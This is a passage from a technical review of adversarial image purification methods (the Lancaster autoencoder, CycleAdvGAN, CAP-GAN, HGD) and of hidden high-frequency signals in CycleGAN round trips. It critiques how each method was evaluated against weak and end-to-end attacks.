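- SSAH, which confines its changes to fine, high-frequency detail

Most of the attack budgets are small. FGSM can change a pixel by up to 0.008, PGD by 0.01 and BIM by 0.03. These are about 2.0, 2.6 and 7.7 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale, so only BIM comes near the usual eight. PGD's step size is 0.02, twice its budget, so every step moves a pixel all the way to one of its two limits, and the attack can't make the small adjustments PGD is designed to make.

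In the "seen" experiment, Li and colleagues attacked the test images with the same method they used in stage 2. In the "unseen" experiment, they drew the training attack at random from the other six, but they don't say which attack they drew for which test. The choice could matter a good deal, because training on PGD is close to training on BIM, while JSMA resembles neither.

### The results

Li and colleagues compared their system with twelve others. The best of these on average was DRR, an autoencoder trained on image features combined with both correct and incorrect labels. The scores are percentages, and higher is better:

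| Test images | Lancaster, seen | DRR, seen | Lancaster, unseen | DRR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.9 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| FGSM | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| PGD | 80.0 | 79.6 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| SSAH | 79.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| DeepFool | 69.1 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| BIM | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 61.8 | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| JSMA | 72.4 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
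| Average of all eight | 72.3 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Average of the seven attacks | 70.1 | 68.7 | 68.4 | 68.4 |

The Lancaster system beats DRR in every row with seen attacks. With unseen attacks, the harder and more realistic case, its lead of 0.1 points comes almost entirely from clean images. Over the seven attacks alone, the lead is 0.03 points, which is within the table's rounding error, and DRR does better against PGD, BIM and JSMA.

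Tuning could also explain a lead that small. Li and colleagues chose the weight of the KL terms and the number of layers by trying several values on ImageNet-R, which they also used for the final test. The best setting scored 70.1%, the figure they report as their result on seen attacks.

The Lancaster system looks much better in the comparison with supervised methods. Robust Recovery (RR), the only rival that the Lancaster researchers describe as rebuilding a clean picture, fell from an average of 70.3% with seen attacks to 56.9% with unseen ones, while the Lancaster system lost only 1.5 points. On its face, this supports the claim that training on pairs makes a purifier specific to the attack it learned from.

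RR's score on clean images also fell, from 86.5% to 74.6%, and the other four supervised methods lost between 9 and 12 points on them. Clean images contain no attack, and the training attacks in both experiments came from the same list of seven, so it is hard to see why changing the match between training and test attacks would lower these scores so much. Perhaps something else differed between the two experiments.

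It is also unclear which part of the design produces the scores. Li and colleagues show a few pictures in which their system's output looks closer to the original than a plain autoencoder's with the same layers. But they don't give the plain autoencoder's score, or test the system without the loop or without the loss on the codes. Their poster (Li, Angelov and Suri, *Rethinking Self-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Adversarial Image Recovery*) lists an ablation study, a test with parts of the system removed, under future work.

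### What the score counts

None of these percentages is a robust accuracy. Li and colleagues define the recovery rate as "the ratio of correctly recovered pixels to all pixels", but they don't say how close a pixel has to be to count as correct.

They also don't clearly say what they compare the output with. In the text, they describe comparing the input image with the reconstruction, and in their diagram of the test they label that input "Clean or Attacked". Taken literally, this comparison would give a perfect score to a purifier that returned every attacked image unchanged.

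Presumably they meant the clean original, but the score is still hard to interpret without knowing what an attacked image would score with no purifier. The score can't require exact matches, because an autoencoder would hardly reproduce 87.9% of pixel values exactly. But with a tolerance of three brightness steps, unpurified FGSM and PGD images would score 100%, well above the 65.9% and 80.0% in the table. Unpurified BIM images would also score 100% with the 16-step tolerance that Liu and colleagues used for their maps.

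The scores also follow an odd pattern for a pixel count. FGSM and PGD both change nearly every pixel, FGSM by about two brightness steps and PGD by about two and a half, yet recovery is 14 points lower for FGSM. JSMA leaves most pixels unchanged, but its score is more than 15 points below the score for clean images.

The tables may report something other than pixel counts. Their columns are headed "DR", which Li and colleagues use elsewhere for "detection rate", and in a passage on robustness they call the results "detection accuracy". Several of the rival methods don't produce images. DINOv2, for example, turns an image into a list of features, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they counted its recovered pixels. Another rival, DTBA, comes from a paper about attacking radio signal classifiers.

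Whatever the score counts, it doesn't measure how often a classifier labels the purified images correctly, which is what a defender needs to know. Li and colleagues don't name a classifier that their attacks were meant to fool, or report its accuracy before or after purification.

### Which attackers the system faced

At most, the attacker had access to the classifier but not the purifier. Li and colleagues mention white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks in their review of earlier work, but they don't say which kind they ran. They don't describe any query attacks, BPDA or gradients computed through the purifier.

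An end-to-end attack would be easy to run because the purifier is ten convolutional layers in a row, six from the adversarial encoder and four from the clean decoder.

Even BPDA might be enough to defeat the Lancaster system. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists two diffusion purifiers whose accuracy fell from 86% and 88% on clean images to 17% and 5% under a deterministic version of BPDA. There is no particular reason to expect the Lancaster system to do better, and its robust accuracy against such an attacker is unknown.

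### Related and later work from the same group

The group did measure classification accuracy for another purifier, which it presented at the same conference. *UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024), co-written by all three of the recovery paper's authors, trained a denoising autoencoder on clean CIFAR-10 images and their FGSM versions. Its loss compares pixels, local structure and the features that a classifier extracts from the image. The feature comparison directly trains the autoencoder to preserve what the classifier uses, and the Lancaster loop has no equivalent.

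PGD with a budget of 0.01 cut the accuracy of an undefended VGG-16 classifier to 0.05%, and the denoiser brought it back to 83.58%. Accuracy on clean images was 93.10%. These accuracies are better evidence than a pixel score, but Lopez Pellicer and colleagues don't describe any attack through the denoiser. At least one of their attacks also seems to have malfunctioned. When they raised PGD's budget from 0.01 to 0.3, the undefended classifier's accuracy rose to 32.12%. A working attack can't get weaker with a larger budget, because every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one.

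After the recovery paper, the three authors worked on detection, which means flagging attacked images rather than repairing them. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li, Angelov and Suri, 2024), they trained a detector on clean images only and tested it with the same seven attacks and nearly identical settings. On ImageNet-R it correctly identified 93.8% of clean images and 86.8% of attacked ones. *Robust Self-Supervised Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) is a shorter account of the detector. Neither paper tests the detector against an attacker who tries to fool it and the classifier at once.

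Two of the three also co-wrote a broad review of defences for self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025). It scores 30 defences on whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, can be interpreted and use few resources. It has no separate criterion for accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence. None of this later work appears to develop the two-autoencoder purifier further.

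## CycleAdvGAN: learning to perturb and to repair together

The Lancaster system mapped clean images back to attacked ones only to train the purifier. An earlier system, CycleAdvGAN, used both directions, with one generator trained to attack images and another to repair them. Lingyun Jiang and colleagues, at a research centre in Zhengzhou, China, introduced it in *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) and published a journal version in 2020.

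CycleAdvGAN combines two earlier ideas. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* introduced AdvGAN, a generator that learns to produce perturbations, so the attacker no longer needs the classifier after training. *APE-GAN* (2017) trained a GAN to remove perturbations before classification. Jiang and colleagues expected that if the attack and defence trained together, each would improve the other.

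### The networks and their losses

The attack generator G_A and the repair generator G_D each output a change to the image, not a whole new image. For a clean image a and an adversarial image b, the two translations are

A(a) = a + G_A(a) and T(b) = b + G_D(b),

where T is the purifier. A defender can look at G_D(b) to see exactly what the purifier altered, and Zhang and colleagues count this kind of visibility among the advantages of translation.

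Each domain also has a discriminator, and the fifth network is the classifier F that the system attacks and protects. The total loss is a weighted sum of four terms. Two are GAN losses, one per direction, with squared errors in place of UNIT's logarithms because they make training more stable. The third is CycleGAN's round-trip loss. The fourth comes from the classifier:

L_adv = E[ℓ(F(A(a)), wrong label)] + E[ℓ(F(T(b)), true label)].

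Here ℓ comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack. It is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the desired class, or zero if that difference is negative.

The classifier loss penalises the class swaps that UNIT's losses allow, because the classifier gives a swapped image the wrong label. It also gives the purifier feedback on faint traces, which UNIT's discriminators cannot provide.

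In return, the method needs labels, though not matched pairs. Image a could be a cat and b an attacked truck, but computing L_adv requires knowing that b shows a truck, so the training is not fully unsupervised. Labels are easier to get than pairs because a person can label an attacked truck without seeing the original. Jiang and colleagues attacked labelled datasets themselves, so they had both the labels and the originals.

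G_D can also satisfy the classifier loss without cleaning the image. It only has to find a small change that moves F's output to the true label, just as an attacker finds one that moves it to a wrong label. In the two-pixel example, suppose G_D adds (0, 0.17) to (0.7, −0.3), whose true label is plus. The result, (0.7, −0.13), has a score of 0.05, so the classifier labels it plus and the classifier loss is zero. Yet nearly half of the perturbation in the second pixel remains, and a tiny further perturbation would flip the label again. The GAN and round-trip losses discourage such partial repairs, but how strongly depends on the weights of the four loss terms, which Jiang and colleagues don't report.

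### Spear and shield on the same side

The two generators don't compete. G_A is trained to fool the bare classifier F, not the defended system F(T(x)), so it isn't rewarded for perturbations that survive repair. The only loss that involves both generators is the round-trip loss, which both are trained to minimise. This loss favours perturbations that G_D can easily undo.

For the attack and the purifier to really compete, the attack would have to pass through the purifier during training. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019) trains an autoencoder this way, to withstand PGD attacks on the autoencoder and classifier together. It contrasts this with an earlier autoencoder that learned from a fixed set of adversarial images and failed against every end-to-end PGD attack. CycleAdvGAN's purifier also learns from a fixed set, supplemented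 only by G_A's cooperative attacks.

### Accuracy before and after repair

Jiang and colleagues tested two small networks on MNIST, A and B, which differ mainly in that B uses dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10 they used two standard networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. The attacks were FGSM and BIM, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, just under the usual 8/255. They trained CycleAdvGAN on one attack at a time and repaired test images made by the same attack. The figures are classification accuracies in per cent:

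| Classifier | Clean, no purifier | FGSM | FGSM, repaired | BIM | BIM, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 98.85 | 6.12 | 98.12 | 0.76 | 94.6 |
| MNIST, network B | 99.14 | 10.53 | 92.45 | 1.1 | 93.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85 | 10.27 | 54.8 | 8.96 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84 | 13.2 | 43.8 | 8.97 | 38.6 |

The MNIST results look excellent, but perturbations are easy to remove from MNIST images. Most pixels in a digit are nearly black or nearly white. A change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo most of it.

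CIFAR-10 images have no such shortcut, and on them the purifier recovered only about 40% to 60% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The BIM attack also seems to have been weak. It left VGG-16 with 8.97% accuracy, whereas in the Lancaster group's UNICAD experiments, PGD with a third of the perturbation budget left an undefended VGG-16 with 0.05%. Jiang and colleagues don't give BIM's step size or number of steps.

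G_A was a stronger attacker than the methods it learned from. When it trained on FGSM images, its attacks cut accuracy to 5.2% for ResNet-18 and 3.6% for VGG-16. When it trained on BIM images, the figures were 1.98% and 2.6%. This is not very surprising, because G_A also trains directly on the classifier's errors. Jiang and colleagues state the same perturbation budgets for all their attacks, but no term in the loss enforces them for G_A.

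Both generators are fast. On the hardware used, repairing what appears to be 10,000 images took 0.53 seconds. Attacking them took 0.52 seconds, compared with 1.73 seconds for FGSM and 18.44 seconds for BIM.

### Transfer between networks, but not between attacks

In a second set of tests, one network served to make the adversarial images and another had to classify them:

| Images made on | Classified by | Attack | Before repair | After repair |
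|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | Network B | FGSM | 46.53 | 98 |
| MNIST, network A | Network B | BIM | 28 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | FGSM | 32.6 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | BIM | 19.7 | 33.7 |

These tests offer some evidence on whether G_D only adds friendly perturbations that suit one classifier. The purifier in the CIFAR-10 rows was presumably trained with VGG-16, which labelled 43.8% of the repaired FGSM images correctly. ResNet-18 labelled 43.1% correctly, so most of the repair seems to carry over to a network that wasn't used in training.

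But ResNet-18 already labelled 32.6% of these images correctly without any repair, so it gained only about ten points. It would label 85% of the clean originals correctly. Both networks end up near 43% despite very different starting points, which suggests that something in the repaired images is limiting accuracy. The purifier may be damaging their content. Passing clean images through G_D and measuring the drop in accuracy would test this, but Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test. As in UNIT, no loss trains the purifier to leave clean images unchanged.

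Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier defences for working only against certain attacks, but they show transfer only between networks. They report no results for a purifier trained on FGSM images and tested on BIM images, or the reverse.

### Do clean and adversarial images follow two distributions?

Jiang and colleagues conclude from their results that adversarial and clean data "are not twins" but follow two different distributions. The phrase comes from *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* by Gong, Wang and Ku (2017). They trained a detector, a second network that labels each image as clean or adversarial, and it was more than 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

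The claim that adversarial images have a different distribution from the originals is trivially true in one sense, since shifting nearly every pixel of every picture by 0.03 changes the distribution. A defence requires the stronger claim that adversarial images share some trait an attacker cannot avoid introducing.

Gong and colleagues' experiments count against that stronger claim. They trained a CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM images with ε = 0.03, the same attack and budget used to train CycleAdvGAN. It caught 99.97% of new images with that budget and all of those with larger ones, but only 0.3% when they lowered ε to 0.01. This real network has the same flaw as the two-pixel purifier, which ignored any perturbation below 0.28. A detector trained only on FGSM also failed on JSMA, although one trained on both attacks handled both. Gong and colleagues compare the difference between FGSM and JSMA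 images to the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. By that account, there are many adversarial domains, one for each type of attack and perhaps one for each budget.

An attacker can also choose which domain the adversarial images come from. In the two-pixel example, a sixth of all the perturbations of (1, 0) within the budget fool the undefended classifier, but FGSM always produces the same one. A discriminator trained with (0.7, −0.3) as its only adversarial example has learned to recognize the images FGSM produces, and other attacks may produce different ones.

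Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the claim by attacking ten detectors, including the one from Gong and colleagues. They merged the classifier and detector into a single classifier with an extra "adversarial" class. The score for this class is the original classifier's highest score multiplied by one plus the detector's output, which is positive when the detector flags an image. If the highest score is 5 and the detector outputs 0.4, the extra class scores 7 and the image is classified as adversarial. If the attacker can lower the detector's output to −0.2, the extra class scores 4 and the image keeps the original classifier's label.

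An ordinary attack on this merged network succeeded every time. The perturbations had to be only about 10% larger on MNIST, and less than 5% larger on CIFAR-10, than those needed against the classifier alone. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from regular ones. Jiang and colleagues cite the detector but not Carlini and Wagner's reply, which appeared two years before their work.

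Successful translation adds little to the argument. It fits with a learnable difference between clean images and FGSM or BIM images, but the detector had already shown that difference. It can't show that all adversarial images share a trait, because the training and test images came from the same attack. It also doesn't show that the discriminators found a difference, since the classifier loss could account for much of the gain in accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues report no run without that loss.

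They also measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.31 for FGSM, 0.35 for BIM and 0.44 for G_A. They interpret the higher value as a more stable update direction, but G_A runs only once per image and has no updates to compare. If the similarity was measured between perturbations of different images, G_A adds a partly similar pattern to each of them. Such a pattern would be easy to recognise and subtract, but another attacker would not have to use it.

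### The missing attackers

The tests of G_D used only FGSM and BIM images, made on either the classifier it protected or another one. None of these attacks accounted for the purifier. Jiang and colleagues call attacks made on the protected classifier "semi-white box", a term from AdvGAN that describes how much access an attack generator needs. As tests of the purifier, these are classifier-only attacks.

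They didn't test G_D against the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, even though they borrowed its loss function, or against query attacks, BPDA or end-to-end gradients. They also didn't report how well G_D repairs images perturbed by its partner, G_A. The tables of transferred attacks have asterisks instead of numbers for those results. These images would probably have been easy to repair, because the round-trip loss trains G_D on images of this kind.

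An end-to-end attack would be as easy to run on CycleAdvGAN as on the Lancaster purifier. Carlini and Wagner ran one on a much simpler purifier, which replaces each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. This blur repaired 80% of the images from a basic Carlini–Wagner attack on the classifier alone. When they attacked the blur and classifier together, the attack needed no larger perturbations than before.

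The closest precedent is APE-GAN. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports a Carlini–Wagner attack on APE-GAN and its classifier together that succeeded on every image tested. The average perturbation, in straight-line distance, rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Repair moved the attacked images further from the originals, so the attack had made the generator itself a source of error. CycleAdvGAN's round-trip loss offers no evident protection against this, because it constrains G_D only on images like those it was trained on. *CAP-GAN* (2021) later kept the cycle but also required purified images to match in the features a network extracts from them.

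## Hidden signals in CycleGAN: what a perfect round trip preserves

UNIT, the Lancaster system and CycleAdvGAN all include some kind of round trip in their training, based on the idea that the original image can't be recovered from a translation that has lost its content. Two groups of researchers examined what ordinary translators preserve to pass this test and found that much of it is invisible.

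### Dots on a white roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture or text.) One network, T, turns photographs into maps, and another, R, turns maps back into photographs. One new photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In T's map, the roof was plain grey, but when R converted the map back, the dots reappeared in exactly the same places. Chu and colleagues saw the same effect with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

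A map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs correspond to the same map. R can't recover the original photograph from the visible map alone, yet the cycle loss penalises every wrong pixel. T can lower this loss by adding the missing details to the map, too faintly for the discriminator to detect.

Chu and colleagues made the signal visible by increasing the contrast within small neighbourhoods of pixels. Areas of the generated map that had looked blank then showed fine texture, and more of it than a real map treated the same way.

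They then added random noise z to the generated map before translating it back, and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = E‖R(T(x) + z) − R(T(x))‖₁.

V almost reached its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, about three brightness steps. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varies little from one pixel to the next, had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph therefore seems to be in a faint, high-frequency signal rather than in the visible map.

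Parts of this signal can be added together. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, R produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the changes to the map of a different photograph did not reliably produce a tree.

### Training as an adversarial attack

Chu and colleagues also ran an adversarial attack on R whose target was a whole picture instead of a wrong label. They chose a photograph x* and adjusted the pixels of an existing map y by gradient descent to minimise ‖R(y) − x*‖. For virtually any starting map, an imperceptible change was enough to make R produce x*.

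The cycle loss ‖R(T(x)) − x‖ has the same form, with T(x) in place of y and x in place of x*. An attacker adjusts the pixels of one map, whereas training adjusts the weights of T so that T produces a suitable map for every photograph. Chu and colleagues therefore describe training as "continually mounting an adversarial attack on G", where G is their name for R.

R also trains to minimise this loss, which makes it easier to attack. As training went on, smaller changes were enough to make R produce a chosen photograph. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, includes the case as an example of collusion between networks.

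### Two measures and two remedies

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, by Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, extends the analysis to UNIT and to a version of MUNIT with an added cycle loss. Besides maps, they used 10,000 frames from the video game GTA V, paired with segmentation maps that colour each pixel by the kind of object it shows, but they trained the translators without using the pairs. In one frame, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the round trip still restored the car, so a good reconstruction is not evidence that the translation was right.

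Their first measure, reconstruction honesty, relies on real segmentation maps having only a few colours. They change every pixel of the generated map to the nearest permitted colour, which erases faint signals, and then translate the map back. The score is the resulting increase in reconstruction error, which should be near zero if the reverse translator uses only the visible map.

The second measure is sensitivity to noise. They add noise to the translated image and calculate the mean squared change in the reconstruction. They then plot this change against the noise's standard deviation and take the area under the curve from zero to 0.2, or about 25 brightness steps.

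Bashkirova and colleagues propose two remedies. One adds noise during training, so that the cycle loss becomes

‖R(T(x) + noise) − x‖₁.

On maps and GTA frames, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.06, or between seven and eight brightness steps. Noise this strong masks a simple signal of three steps, so adding such a signal helps T little.

The other remedy, a "guess loss", adds a discriminator that receives an image and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction. An ordinary discriminator never compares a real and a generated image with the same content, which makes a faint signal hard to find. If the image is a real map, the reconstruction is a map made by T, and a hidden signal should be easier to detect next to the original.

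Lower is better for both measures:

| Model | Honesty, GTA | Sensitivity, GTA | Honesty, maps | Sensitivity, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 21.8 | 251.2 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 12.3 | 222.2 |
| CycleGAN with guess loss | 11.4 | 212.6 | 7.5 | 235.4 |
| CycleGAN with both | 6.1 | 150.6 | −0.45 | 238.3 |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 361.5 | 19.6 | 528.2 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 2.5 | 244.9 | 21.4 | 687.3 |

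On GTA, training with noise cut the honesty score by two thirds and sensitivity by almost four fifths. The translations also improved slightly, with average accuracy per class rising from 22.6% to 24.0%. On maps, the two remedies together brought the honesty score to about zero but reduced sensitivity by only 5%. Some of the remaining sensitivity may not come from hidden signals, since noise of up to about 25 brightness steps can also damage the visible map.

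UNIT and MUNIT have low honesty scores on GTA, but this doesn't mean they translate well. UNIT's accuracy there was only 7.5%, and both remained sensitive to noise.

The remedies may not explain all of the improvement, because Bashkirova and colleagues also changed the weight of the cycle loss. Plain CycleGAN used a weight of 10 in each direction. The runs with guess loss used weights between 1 and 2, and the GTA run with noise used 5 and 3. They also tried 5 and 3 without a remedy and found the translations unreliable, but they give no scores.

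A third experiment avoids this problem for the noise remedy. It translated images of one computer-generated actor into images of another performing the same actions, with the cycle weights kept at 10. Training with noise cut sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and the translation's mean squared error from 32.5 to 22.2.

The actor experiment is also the closest of the three to purification. Each image of one actor has a single counterpart, so translation doesn't require a hidden signal, but Bashkirova and colleagues still found signs of one. The sensitivity was far lower than on the other datasets, though the images differ too much for an exact comparison.

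### Why a round trip conflicts with deletion

Neither group tested a purifier, so the following argument is inferred from their results. Let T now translate adversarial images into clean ones, and R clean images into adversarial ones. Suppose an attacker perturbs the same image x in two different ways, δ₁ and δ₂. If T is a perfect purifier, it returns x both times. A deterministic R then produces the same output both times, which can't match both attacked images. The two reconstruction errors must add up to at least ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖₁.

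A perfect purifier therefore can't bring the cycle loss to zero. T can lower the loss by leaving a trace in the clean image that shows which perturbation it removed.

In the two-pixel example, (0.7, −0.3) and (1, −0.3) are both attacked versions of (1, 0), and both fool the classifier. If T maps both to (1, 0), the reconstruction errors add up to at least 0.3. If T instead maps the second to (1, 0.001), R can learn to rebuild both exactly. A discriminator would have to detect a difference of 0.001 to prevent this.

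That trace is harmless, since it changes the classifier's score by only 0.005. But the cycle loss rewards T for keeping information about the perturbation whether or not that information still affects the classifier, and a weakened copy of the perturbation may be the easiest trace to learn.

A second danger is that T itself may become too sensitive. In the map experiment, R became fragile because it learned to decode faint signals. A defender discards R after training, but in the opposite cycle, R perturbs a clean image and T repairs it. If R adds faint hints about the original, T may learn to amplify tiny changes in its input, which an end-to-end attacker could exploit.

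The closest published support comes from work on photographs of faces. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Adversarial Consistency Loss*, Zhao, Wu and Dong (2020) trained translators to remove glasses. They argue that cycle consistency requires the translated face to contain all the information in the original, and they show results in which traces of the glasses remain.

The conflict should be weakest when the training images are made with FGSM, because R could in principle infer their perturbations from the clean image. It should be stronger with randomly started PGD or a mixture of attacks. A heavy weight on the cycle loss makes the conflict worse. With a light weight, T may reach a lower total loss by allowing some reconstruction error in order to fool the discriminator. By default, UNIT and CycleGAN both weight the cycle loss ten times as heavily as the GAN loss.

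A shared latent space doesn't avoid the conflict, because it implies cycle consistency. The Lancaster loop has the same problem, since it is meant to recover both the attacked image and its code from the supposedly clean picture.

### Round trips that allow deletion

The conflict disappears if R is allowed to generate a new perturbation from the clean image and the loss accepts any valid attack on that image. Zhao and colleagues do something similar when removing glasses from faces. Their return path can draw a different pair, and a discriminator checks whether the result is a plausible variation of the original photograph. The face without glasses therefore doesn't have to retain any trace of the first pair.

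Giving R random noise as an extra input isn't enough; the loss has to change too. Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Augmented CycleGAN* that a pixel-by-pixel cycle loss is still lowest for one particular image, whatever the noise, so the network learns to ignore the noise. In early experiments with CycleGAN, Zhu and colleagues tried replacing the pixel loss with a discriminator but saw no improvement.

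Another solution is to store the missing information outside the image. Almahairi and colleagues use an encoder that compares the original with its translation and records in a separate code what the translation lost. The return path receives this code with the translated image. Chu and colleagues had suggested a fourth image channel for the same purpose. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates the unmatched information inside the network and adds slight noise to the translated image, so that the return path can't rely on a signal hidden in the pixels. A purifier could put the perturbation in such a side channel during training and discard the channel when deployed.

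A simpler option is to drop the cycle that starts from an adversarial image, because it requires the perturbation to be reconstructed. The remaining cycle starts from a clean image and only trains T to recover that image after R has perturbed it, which is what a purifier should do. *Unsupervised Image Denoising with Frequency Domain Knowledge* (2021) uses a one-sided cycle loss to remove ordinary noise from images.

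Adding noise to the loop, as Bashkirova and colleagues did, is less certain to work. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained one network to hide messages in images and another to read them. When they distorted the images before the second network read them, the networks learned to hide messages that survived blurring, cropping and JPEG compression. A purifier trained with noise might likewise learn to hide a sturdier signal, though a discriminator would probably detect it more easily.

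*CAP-GAN* also provides direct evidence that cycle training can help a purifier. It reports that accuracy under BPDA is 20 percentage points higher when training includes the cycle. That result doesn't rule out the conflict, because CAP-GAN was trained only on FGSM images, where the conflict should be weakest. The paper also attributes the gain to the greater variety of inputs that T receives from the reverse translator, and the cycle that starts from a clean image would provide this variety on its own.

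## CAP-GAN: cycle-consistent purification under stronger attacks

The experiments on CycleAdvGAN and the Lancaster system tested only attacks that ignored the purifier. In *CAP-GAN*, Mingu Kang and three colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, trained a purifier with CycleGAN's losses and some additions. They then tested it against several attacks, up to end-to-end PGD, which computes gradients through the purifier and classifier together. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.43% against transferred PGD images and 6.58% against end-to-end PGD.

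The additions address a problem with earlier purifiers, whose repaired images could be very close to the clean originals and still get the wrong label.

### Similar pixels, different features

*APE-GAN* trains its generator on matched pairs of FGSM and clean images, using pixel-wise mean squared error and a GAN loss. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with ε = 0.1 gave the undefended classifier an error rate of 77.8%, which purification cut to 26.4%. On clean images, purification raised the error rate only from 9.9% to 10.3%. All the attacks were computed without taking the generator into account. Some were also fragile, and the paper warns against saving the attacked images as ordinary picture files because rounding to 256 brightness levels seriously degrades the attacks.

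Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, showed that matching pixels can fail badly. They trained two denoisers with a pixel loss on ImageNet photographs. One was a plain autoencoder. The other was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow middle of the network. The figures are for classifier-only attacks with ε = 16/255:

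| Denoiser | Distance from the clean image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-Net | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The U-Net removed more than 60% of the distance, yet accuracy was slightly lower than with no denoiser at all. To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the relative change in each layer of the classifier:

E_l = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖,

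where x̂ is the denoised image and f_l is the output of layer l. On 30 attacked images, the small remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer. At the top it was close to that of the unrepaired images and much larger than that of random noise. They call this the error amplification effect.

A pixel loss that adds up the absolute differences from the clean image can be lower for a purified image that the classifier mislabels than for one it labels correctly. In a two-pixel example, the classifier's score is x1 + 5·x2, and a positive score gives the correct label. The clean image (1, 0) has a score of 1. If a purifier returns (0.95, −0.2), the loss is 0.25, but the score is −0.05 and the label is wrong. If it returns (0.7, 0), the loss is higher, at 0.3, but the score is 0.7 and the label is correct.

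Liao and colleagues therefore replaced the pixel loss with one on the classifier's outputs. Their preferred version of this high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) minimises ‖f(T(x + δ)) − f(x)‖₁, where f gives the classifier's logits, its raw scores for each class. With this loss, the same U-Net's score on the same test rose from 13.8% to 69.2%. Clean accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.7% without a denoiser.

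But HGD's images were further from the clean originals than the attacked images were. On average it subtracted more than the whole perturbation, and it added noise of its own. Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD works partly by adding a "favorable perturbation" that makes the image easier to classify. In the two-pixel example, adding 0.36 to the second pixel of (0.7, −0.3) gives (0.7, 0.06). The score is exactly 1, so the output loss is zero, although neither pixel has its original value.

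The favourable perturbation transfers well between classifiers. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 gave a ResNet 71.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% from a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. HGD also won a defence competition among 107 teams at the NIPS 2017 conference. But Athalye and Carlini's end-to-end attack reduced its accuracy to 0% and could make the classifier output any label they chose.

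### How CAP-GAN trains

CAP-GAN uses both kinds of loss. Kang and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images as the clean domain and perturbed them with FGSM at ε = 8/255 to make the adversarial domain. The purifier T translates adversarial images into clean ones, and the reverse translator R translates clean images into adversarial ones.

The pixel losses are CycleGAN's GAN loss and cycle loss, plus an identity loss, ‖T(x) − x‖₁, which penalises T for changing a clean image. UNIT and CycleAdvGAN have no equivalent of the identity loss.

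The first feature loss trains an attention module, which is supposed to mark the regions that distinguish the two domains. It comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *U-GAT-IT*, a system for translations such as turning selfies into anime portraits. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the image into a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where certain patterns occur.
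2. A small auxiliary classifier condenses each map into a single number and learns a weight for it, so that the weighted sum indicates which domain the image came from.
3. The module multiplies each map by its weight and passes the results to the decoder.

The decoder therefore receives a stronger signal from the maps that best separate the domains. In selfies, these maps highlighted areas such as the eyes and mouth. Kang and colleagues hoped that they would highlight the perturbation in attacked images. (Their formula averages each map over the whole image before it reaches the decoder, which would leave nothing to draw a picture from. Presumably they pass on the weighted maps themselves, as Kim and colleagues do.)

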